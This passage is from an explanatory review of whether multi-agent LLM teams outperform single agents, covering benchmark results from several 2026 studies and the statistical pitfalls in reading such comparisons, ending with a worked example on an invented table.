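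| 8B team without structured memory | 21.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| 32B alone, with tools | 23.0% | 60.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |

The 8B team roughly matched the single 32B agent on three benchmarks and beat it by 10 points on AIME. The AIME result doesn't come from collaboration, because with reasoning on, the orchestrator never called on the other agents for an AIME problem. It called on them only five times for the 198 GPQA questions. Removing the structured memory lowered both scores to about those of the 8B model working alone without tools. The gain therefore seems to come from the orchestrator rereading its own analysis of the question, which a single agent could also do.

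On GAIA and MuSiQue, where the orchestrator did delegate work, the team answered only two more questions correctly on each benchmark than the single 8B agent with tools. A team built entirely from the 32B model scored 23.6% on GAIA, answering one more question correctly than the single 32B agent.

Turning on reasoning in the orchestrator raised the team's GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%, while turning it on only in the workers raised it to 15.8%. With a reasoning 8B orchestrator, the team scored almost the same with 1.7B workers (23.0%) as with 32B workers (23.6%). Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits these teams more than execution does. In the mixture-of-agents experiment on MMLU-Pro, by contrast, small proposers greatly lowered a large aggregator's score. Each proposer had to answer the whole question, while the workers in these teams mostly searched, ran code and read files.

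### Current frontier models on one planning problem

*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents and teams using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They had to plan power plants, batteries and grid upgrades at the lowest annual cost within a carbon emissions limit. An agent set bounds on what could be built, and an optimisation program then chose the investments and the system's hourly operation. Another program checked the effects on local power lines. The agent read the results, revised its design and decided when to stop.

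The single agent did all of this in one conversation and kept notes on its strategy. The team had ten roles, which included specialists who made proposals, an orchestrator who chose one to test, and reviewers who criticised the result. Both kept their cheapest design that passed every check. This table shows how much more the team's plan cost each year than the single agent's, so a negative number favours the team:

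| Scenario | Single GPT-6.1 Sol agent's plan, $ billion | GPT-6.1 Sol: team minus single, $ million | Claude Opus 5.5: team minus single, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2023 | 8.03 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| New York, 2030 | 6.56 | +2.4 | 0 |
| New York, 2035 | 8.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Central US, 2030 | 47.90 | +85.6 | −54.8 |
| Central US, 2035 | 55.96 | +10.7 | +2.1 |
| South Africa, 2030 | 12.02 | +0.4 | −31.8 |
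| South Africa, 2035 | 14.37 | +19.5 | +0.3 |
| Mexico, 2030 | 22.26 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Brazil, 2030 | 24.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil, 2035 | 33.74 | 0 | 0 |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent found a cheaper plan than the team in seven scenarios and tied in three. With Claude Opus 5.5, the team's plan was cheaper in three scenarios, more expensive in two and tied in five. The single GPT-6.1 Sol agent had or tied for the lowest cost of all four systems in every scenario.

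No team differed from its single agent by more than 0.3%, and Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they can't tell how much results vary between runs. The differences may also be small because the optimisation program made most of the detailed decisions, which left the agents little room to improve on one another. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that teams hurt frontier models, but it gives no sign that ten specialised roles help them on this task.

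### What the gains depend on

The gains were clearest when the work could be split into separate parts. Anthropic's subagents could research different companies, and agents on the forum could test different ideas at the same time. The financial analysis in which Kim and colleagues found a 28.2-point gain could also be divided, as could the work of the expert-designed pipeline, which calculated each investor's price limit separately. Gains were among the weakest in electricity planning, where each new design depended on the results of the last one. The agents there divided a single decision among specialists and critics, which added opinions but did not increase the number of experiments.

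Teams can also help when a task involves more material than one agent can handle. Qwen3.8-27B agents working alone on Graph Node Classification averaged 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents with a forum reached 57.4 in six hours, using as many agent-hours as one agent working for 12. But the better of two agents working separately reached 57.6, so the benefit here came from a second attempt, not from the forum messages. Teams may become less useful for handling large amounts of material as models get better at using long contexts.

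Communication is much safer when a program can check the results. In the forum teams, unlike in a debate, the program kept the best submission so far, so a bad suggestion could waste time but couldn't lower the score. In the earlier formula for corrections and reversals, b is therefore zero for the recorded result. Agents could also test a teammate's idea before relying on it. In one groundwater run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a newly posted solution within ten minutes. Such copying can make a large team settle on one approach too early, which may be why teams of 100 did worse.

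A checker lets a team keep a good idea, but the team still has to find ideas that a single agent would miss. The electricity planners also had programs to evaluate every design, but their teams gained little or nothing.

### Faster answers and better answers

A team can save time even if its answers are no better. Anthropic reported that running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. If a share s of the work must be done in sequence and n agents divide the rest equally, the team needs s + (1 − s)/n of the time one agent would take. With ten agents and s = 0.2, the team needs 28% of the time, which makes it 3.6 times as fast. A 90% saving requires less than a tenth of the work to be sequential. One agent can also send several searches at once, so some of Anthropic's saving may not require a team.

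The small-agent teams were faster because their orchestrator read only short notes, while a single agent had to reread its whole conversation after every tool call. The workers ran one after another, so parallel work saved no time. With reasoning on, the 8B team averaged 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 24.8 for the single 8B agent with tools and 34.3 for the 32B one. On the benchmarks where the team delegated work, this speed gain was much clearer than the accuracy gain.

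Speed also matters in the largest demonstrations of agent teams. In 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the software, reports that the work took 11 days and required proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents shared a tree of statements, worked on different branches in parallel and used the proof checker Lean to verify each step. Anthropic says the team wrote about six billion tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would have needed almost two years just to write them.

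*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two other results from that year. In one, a Claude model coordinating about sixty subagents raised the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%. In the other, about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, for $20,000.

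These projects show that teams of strong models can complete very large tasks. The work could be split into separate parts, and the results could often be checked. But none of these accounts compares the team with a single agent given the same model, tools and number of tokens, so they can't show how much the agents gained from reading one another's work, or whether a single agent would have succeeded with enough time.

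### Training models to cooperate

Epoch AI argues that models trained to work together could gain much more from working in teams. The systems it describes mostly rely on written instructions that fix each agent's role, and Anthropic's prompt specified how many subagents to start. Epoch AI compares these instructions to telling a model to think step by step, which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. It expects developers to train models to decide how many agents to start, how to divide the work and how to resolve conflicts.

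The forum teams' behaviour suggests that such training could help. Without assigned roles, agents developed their own habits, such as announcing an experiment so that nobody else would run it. But in the two runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements with submissions, a third of the announcements named something a teammate had tried minutes earlier. Training might reduce this duplication and help agents recognise when a team is exploring too few ideas.

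Tests of trained orchestration have had mixed results. MAS-Orchestra beat voting on some tasks with GPT-5 but trailed sampled baselines on average in the later study. It trains only the orchestrator, so these results don't show what would happen if every agent learned to cooperate.

Multi-agent gains would also be harder to measure if models learned to start subagents whenever they are useful. A call to one model may then already involve several agents, just as a plain call now often includes step-by-step reasoning. Researchers would have to switch that ability off to get a single-agent baseline.

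Epoch AI's forecast of widespread gains depends on whether most economically valuable tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context. Epoch AI believes they can, but calls the actual proportion of such tasks an open problem.

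## How steady are the gains, and what can a benchmark table show?

A gain in one paper's table may disappear with another model, another benchmark or just another run. Someone choosing a system needs to know how often that happens and how large a difference in a table must be to indicate a real gain.

### Does the sign hold?

Zhang and colleagues ran five debate methods with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on nine benchmarks, which gave each method 36 pairings of model and benchmark. They repeated each experiment three times and used a statistical test at the 5% level to decide whether the method won, tied or lost against a single chain of thought:

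| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| AgentVerse | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| ChatEval | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 2 | 13 | 21 |
| Multi-Persona (two opponents and a judge) | 0 | 8 | 28 |

No method won more than 14% of its pairings. For a method that made no difference, the test would still show about one false win and one false loss in 36 pairings, so Exchange-of-Thought's two wins are close to what chance would produce. One of AgentVerse's best results was 85.6% on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, against 78.1% for chain-of-thought, but AgentVerse had the advantage of running its code and evaluating the result before answering.

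The debates were still about as repeatable as a single agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the standard deviation over three runs averaged 0.85 points for chain-of-thought, 0.74 for the debate of Du and colleagues and about 1 for Multi-Persona. Du and colleagues' debate scored 6.0 points below chain-of-thought on MMLU and 2.5 points above it on MATH, both large differences compared with the variation between runs. (The paper's text puts this debate behind on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but its table has it ahead on MATH and GSM8K.) A second run would probably have put the same method ahead on each benchmark, but the result on one benchmark would have been a poor predictor of the result on the other.

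Whether a team does better or worse than a single agent can also depend on what researchers measure. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single agent with three team designs: a panel of specialists, a debate and a layered mixture-of-agents. The tasks were medical exam questions, questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in a discharge summary. The researchers scored the answers and also had another model split each explanation into separate claims and check them for hallucinations, meaning claims that are false or lack support.

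The teams had better task scores in 23 of 36 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 36 coin tosses give 23 or more heads about 7% of the time, and several comparisons share the same single-agent run. The hallucination rate changed by more than the margin of error in 12 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.2 3B. On the exam questions, for example, the panel lowered the share of hallucinated claims from 15.3% to 13.1% with GPT-5.4-mini and raised it from 29.7% to 32.6% with Llama.

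The direction seems to depend more on the model than on the team design, because no model appears on both sides. Another test supports this. When GPT-5.4-mini took over the last step of a Qwen3-32B mixture and the other agents' texts stayed the same, the share of claims that the references contradicted fell from 9.3% to 4.3%. Jang and colleagues ran each system only once on 200 items per task, so small differences between the designs mean little.

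In trading, a team changed the risk more consistently than the return. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, gave models $10,000 accounts of pretend money and let them trade shares and cryptocurrencies for 30 days in April and May 2026. The table shows the team's result minus the single agent's. Returns and losses are in percentage points:

| Model | Number of sharp gains | Return | Average tail loss | Largest fall from a peak |
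|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2 | +3.72 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2 | +2.57 | +0.26 | +0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +2.45 | +0.38 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3-Max | +6 | −4.39 | +0.26 | +2.85 |

All four teams had more sharp gains and deeper losses. A team that held larger positions would show the same pattern even if its agents were no better at trading. The four models also traded in the same market during the same month, so the table is closer to one observation than to four. Pairs of teams swapped places in the return ranking 29 times that month. The GPT-5.4 team scored 0.012 out of 1 for diversity of roles, which means one role did almost everything. Its extra 2.45 points are therefore very unlikely to have come from specialists working together.

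### Running the same system again

*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare repeatability directly. It ran a team and a single agent 20 times each on a planning problem in which routes must not collide and a lower score is better. The team reached the target score in all 20 runs and the single agent in 16, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Their median search times differed by only seven seconds, but the single agent's search time varied 1.75 times as much as the team's.

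Agents can achieve part of that steadiness without communicating. When three single agents searched in parallel and the program kept the best result, the standard deviation of the search time was 198 seconds, compared with 398 for one agent and about 227 for the team. But the three agents were less dependable in reaching the target, which they missed in four runs, and in one of those they ended with colliding routes.

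Most other repeated-run studies cover only single agents or only teams, but they show how large ordinary variation is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran single agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. If each system's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, and two identical systems would differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty.

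*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how easily variation between runs can be mistaken for the effect of an agent. The system ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and further agents then check and explain the ranking. Removing one of these later agents can't change the ranking, but when the researchers removed them one at a time and reran the whole system on 624 patients, the score changed by up to 2.4 points. The largest change was an increase after they removed the agent that writes the explanations, which could be misread as evidence that this agent made the diagnoses worse.

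Grading also adds noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), scores across three complete repeats of a tool-use test had standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When a model graded the same transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79, so the grader may account for much of the variation. The models ranked in the same order in every repeat.

Teams built on stronger models may be steadier. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran one multi-agent system three times with each of three models. The standard deviation was 3.2 points with GPT-4o and 1.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Sonnet team had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for the other two teams. The comparison did not include a single agent, so Sonnet itself may be more predictable, with or without a team.

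Li and colleagues report that some team sizes are especially unstable, with the standard deviation peaking at 12.7 points for five agents on formal logic. But that test has only 17 questions. If a system had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/17), or 12.1 points, by chance alone. The peak is therefore poor evidence that five agents destabilise one another.

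Extra model calls could make results more or less steady. Voting over several answers averages out their errors, but *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that methods with more calls have more chances to meet a faulty web page or other problem in the environment. If each call had a 1% chance of a fatal problem, 10 calls would fail about 10% of the time and 40 calls about 33%. Steady results are also not necessarily good ones. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, found that a system for credit applications can be perfectly reproducible even after it has lost the ability to distinguish between cases.

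### Too few tasks

Even a system that never varied between runs would have an uncertain score, because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. For a success rate p on n tasks, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 20 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the square root is 0.112 and the margin is ±22 points. Since n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks:

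| Tasks | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±21.9 points |
| 50 | ±13.9 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 200 | ±6.9 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it combines the errors of both. If both systems attempt the same tasks and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, the gain has the same margin of error as a single score. With no correlation, the margin is 1.4 times as large. At a correlation of 0.5, a study needs almost 800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

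Three runs on 50 tasks give less reliable evidence of a gain than one run on 150 tasks, because the 50 tasks may happen to suit the same system every time. In Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment, the GPT-5 nano team's gain on airline tasks was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −6.7 to +12.7. Each system had 150 conversations, but these covered only 50 different tasks.

Counting how often a rule predicts the right sign does not avoid the problem. Yang and Shi simulated a test like the one behind the 45% rule, with 16 pairs of model and benchmark and 20 tasks in each. The rule predicted the right sign 74% of the time on average when gains fell by 0.3 points per point of ability, and 60% of the time when gains didn't depend on ability.

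### How a gain can create its own trend

Researchers often plot each model's gain from a multi-agent system against its single-agent score to see whether weak models benefit most. Luck alone makes such a plot slope downwards, because a lucky single-agent run raises the score and lowers the measured gain.

Yang and Shi calculated the size of this effect. Let p be a model's true single-agent success rate and e the luck in the measurement, so that the measured score is P = p + e. Let the team's true gain be g + βp, where β says how much the gain changes with each point of ability. With u for the luck in the team's score, the measured gain is

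Δ = (g + βp) + u − e.

The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of Δ and P divided by the variance of P. If ability and the two kinds of luck are independent, only two parts of the covariance remain. Ability appears in both quantities and contributes βσₚ², where σₚ² is the variance of true ability. The luck e appears in P with a plus sign and in Δ with a minus sign, and contributes −σₑ². Therefore

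slope = (βσₚ² − σₑ²) / (σₚ² + σₑ²).

Now let λ = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₑ²), the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between models. The formula becomes

slope = λβ − (1 − λ).

Suppose true ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across models and luck has a standard deviation of 10, which is what a test with 25 tasks gives at 50% accuracy. Ability then accounts for 400/500 of the variance in single-agent scores, so λ = 0.8. If the true gain doesn't depend on ability, β is zero and the measured slope is 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. A model that scores 10 points higher alone will, on average, seem to gain 2 points less from a team, although its true gain is the same.

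The same effect can create a false threshold. If a team adds 3 points to every model and single agents average 45%, the fitted line is 3 − 0.2(P − 45), which reaches zero at P = 60%. Teams would appear to stop helping above 60%, even though they add 3 points at every level. The effect can also hide a real trend. If β were +0.25, so that stronger models gained more, the fitted slope would be 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.

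The bias is smaller when some of the same luck affects both the team's score and the single agent's, for example because both received the same easy tasks. If this shared part (the covariance of e and u) is half of σₑ², the slope in the first example is −0.1 instead of −0.2.

A measure of ability from other tasks removes the bias. Call it x = p + e′, where e′ is the luck on those other tasks. It has nothing to do with e, so the negative term drops out of the covariance and the slope is

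λ′β, with λ′ = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₑ′²).

When β is zero, this slope is also zero, so the separate measure can't create a false trend. It can make a real trend look weaker. When β is −0.3 and λ′ is 0.8, the slope is −0.24, while the plot against the model's own score would give −0.44.

In Yang and Shi's simulations with no true trend, the ordinary method falsely found a falling gain 19% to 20% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% for the separate measure and 2.5% for an ideal test. But the separate measure is also less likely to find a real but gentle trend. With 18 combinations of model and task type and a true slope of −0.2, it detected the trend 74% of the time.

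The measure of model strength also has to test the right ability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 34% of the telecom tasks as a single agent but averaged 78% on the airline and retail tasks, so judging it by its airline and retail scores would class it as a strong model on telecom tasks, which it usually failed. If the aim is to measure how well a model already does a particular task, a separate set of tasks of the same kind would be a better choice.

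### Small differences and hidden ones

One gain in the clinical study looks small because the scores are near 100%. The best DeepSeek team raised accuracy from 87.5% to 89.5% on exam questions and from 93.5% to 95.0% on questions about discharge notes. The second gain is smaller in points, but it removed a larger share of the errors, 3 of 13 (23%) compared with 4 of 25 (16%).

Expressing gains as shares of errors doesn't make the second result more certain, because it still depends on a net change of three questions. Even if the team corrected three answers and spoiled none, all three changes would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). A benchmark on which the single agent makes only 13 errors provides little evidence about what a team adds, and using harder questions would help more than changing the formula.

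An average can also hide large changes in both directions. The GPT-5 nano team gained 2.7 points on airline tasks, doing better on 13 tasks, worse on 11 and the same on 26. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela found 96 questions that only the single Qwen3-30B agent solved and 60 that only the sequential team solved, out of 1,175. The single agent therefore led by 3.1 points, but the two systems had different results on 13% of the questions.

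Those two counts are also the best way to judge the lead. Questions that both systems solved, or that neither did, don't show which is better. If each of the remaining 156 were equally likely to favor either system, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of √156, or 12.5. The actual difference of 36 is 2.9 times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

A second run of the single agent would have solved some of the 60 questions that only the team solved. In one comparison of CausalOdyssey with and without one of its agents, 57 of the 624 patients had a different outcome, although the removed agent could not have affected any of them. One of the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. To show that a team and a single agent have different strengths,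 researchers should first run the single agent twice and count how many tasks it solves in only one of the runs.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

Many tables compare a single agent with the best of several team designs. If four team designs and a single agent are equally good, and their scores differ only by luck, each of the five is equally likely to come first. The best team design then beats the single agent 80% of the time.

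The false gain is larger when there are fewer tasks. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. With 20 tasks at 50% accuracy, the standard deviation is 11.2 points, so the best of four teams would seem to gain 11.5 points if the systems' results were independent, and about 8 if they had a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues' check of the 45% rule also used the best of four designs on 20 tasks.

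Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the same bias affects single-agent baselines when researchers pick the best of many settings, and recommends choosing the setting on one part of the data and measuring it on another. With 200 tasks, for example, a researcher could pick the design on 100 and report its gain on the other 100. This widens the margin of error, but if the designs are equally good, the expected gain from picking among them falls to zero.

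### What else moves the score

In conversational tests, an agent's score also depends on the model that plays the customer. Yang and Shi cite an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which the same agent's success rate on retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed. That 8.9-point difference is larger than many gains reported for multi-agent teams.

Changing the simulated customer changes the gain if it affects the two systems differently. In Yang and Shi's test, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.1 as the airline customer lowered the single GPT-5 nano agent's score by 5.3 points and raised the team's by 2.0, so the team's gain rose from 2.7 points to 10.0. With the two Gemini models, the same replacement made the team's loss 3 to 4 points worse. None of these three changes in gain or loss was clearly larger than chance, but a study with one simulated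 customer can't rule out that another would reverse a small gain.

Question wording mattered less in the one comparison that tested it. Tran and Kiela made a light rewrite of the MuSiQue questions by swapping stock phrases, such as "when was" for "at what time was", and a deep rewrite in which Gemini 2.5 Flash rephrased the whole question. They tested Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original questions and both rewrites, with limits of 1,000 and 2,000 thinking tokens. The single agent beat the sequential team in all 12 comparisons, by 2.5 to 6.0 points.

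Deep rewriting of the questions raised the single Gemini agent's score from 33.1% to 35.8% at 1,000 tokens, while light rewriting lowered it slightly. Tran and Kiela suspect that the models had memorised the original questions. That would not easily explain the increase, because memorising the original wording should make a rewritten question harder. Gemini may have made some clumsy questions clearer when it rewrote them.

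Token limits turned out to be much less reliable, because Gemini treats them as guidance. With 10,000 thinking tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported the following averages on MuSiQue:

| System | Thinking tokens reported | Visible reasoning, estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,687 | 359 |
| Sequential team | 1,681 | 977 |
| Debate | 4,390 | 1,686 |

The single agent and the sequential team used the same amount of reasoning by Google's count, but the team used 2.7 times as much when measured by visible text. Tran and Kiela call the reported counts inflated. However, Google may be counting reasoning that it doesn't show, which would make the visible text the misleading measure. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increased the single agent's visible reasoning only from 354 to 359 tokens.

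The lowest limit shows how this can create a gain for teams. With a 100-token limit on MuSiQue, the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent used a reported 84 thinking tokens and scored 30.8%, while the sequential team used a reported 320 and scored 39.3%. At a limit of 1,000, the reported counts were 816 for the single agent and 644 for the team, and the single agent led by 1.3 points. The team's 8.5-point lead at the 100-token limit came with almost four times as much reasoning, so it isn't evidence that dividing the work helps when reasoning is scarce.

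### Reading a table step by step

Consider an invented paper whose abstract reports that Team B "adds 14 points for small models, and the benefit fades as models improve". Its authors ran every system once on the same 200 tasks. They measured ability on a separate benchmark and gave the vote as many tokens as Team B:

| Model | Ability on other tasks | Single agent | Vote | Team A | Team B | Tasks only Team B solved | Tasks only the vote solved |
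|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 40% | 47% | 45% | 54% | 34 | 20 |
| Medium | 60% | 58% | 64% | 61% | 69% | 27 | 17 |
| Large | 85% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 5 | 3 |

The small model's 14-point gain is measured against a single agent that used far fewer tokens. Team B's gains over the vote are 7, 5 and 1 points, so at least half of each gain over the single agent is available without communication.

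Of the 54 tasks that only one system solved with the small model, Team B solved 14 more than the other system. By luck alone, that lead would have a standard deviation of √54, or 7.3, so it is 1.9 standard deviations. The leads for the other two models are 1.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. None is convincing alone, but across all three models Team B won 66 of these tasks and lost 40, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations. The true figure is somewhat less certain because all three models attempted the same 200 tasks.

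Team A, the other design tested, scored lower than the vote with every model. Highlighting the better of two designs exaggerates its gain, though not by much here. Doubling the p-value, a simple correction for having two chances to succeed, raises it from about 0.012 to 0.025.

The claim that the benefit fades has weaker support. Ability was measured on separate tasks, so the trend isn't an artefact of lucky baselines. But the gain falls from 7 points to 1, a drop of 6 points with a standard error of about 4. Team B also removed a growing share of the vote's errors, 13% with the small model, 14% with the medium one and 20% with the large one. The last figure is a net change of two tasks, so it can't show that the benefit grows either.

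On tasks like these, Team B probably beats a vote of equal cost by a few points with the small and medium models. The table supports only this claim, which is narrower than the abstract's. Testing whether the large model benefits too would require new tasks that it fails about half the time.
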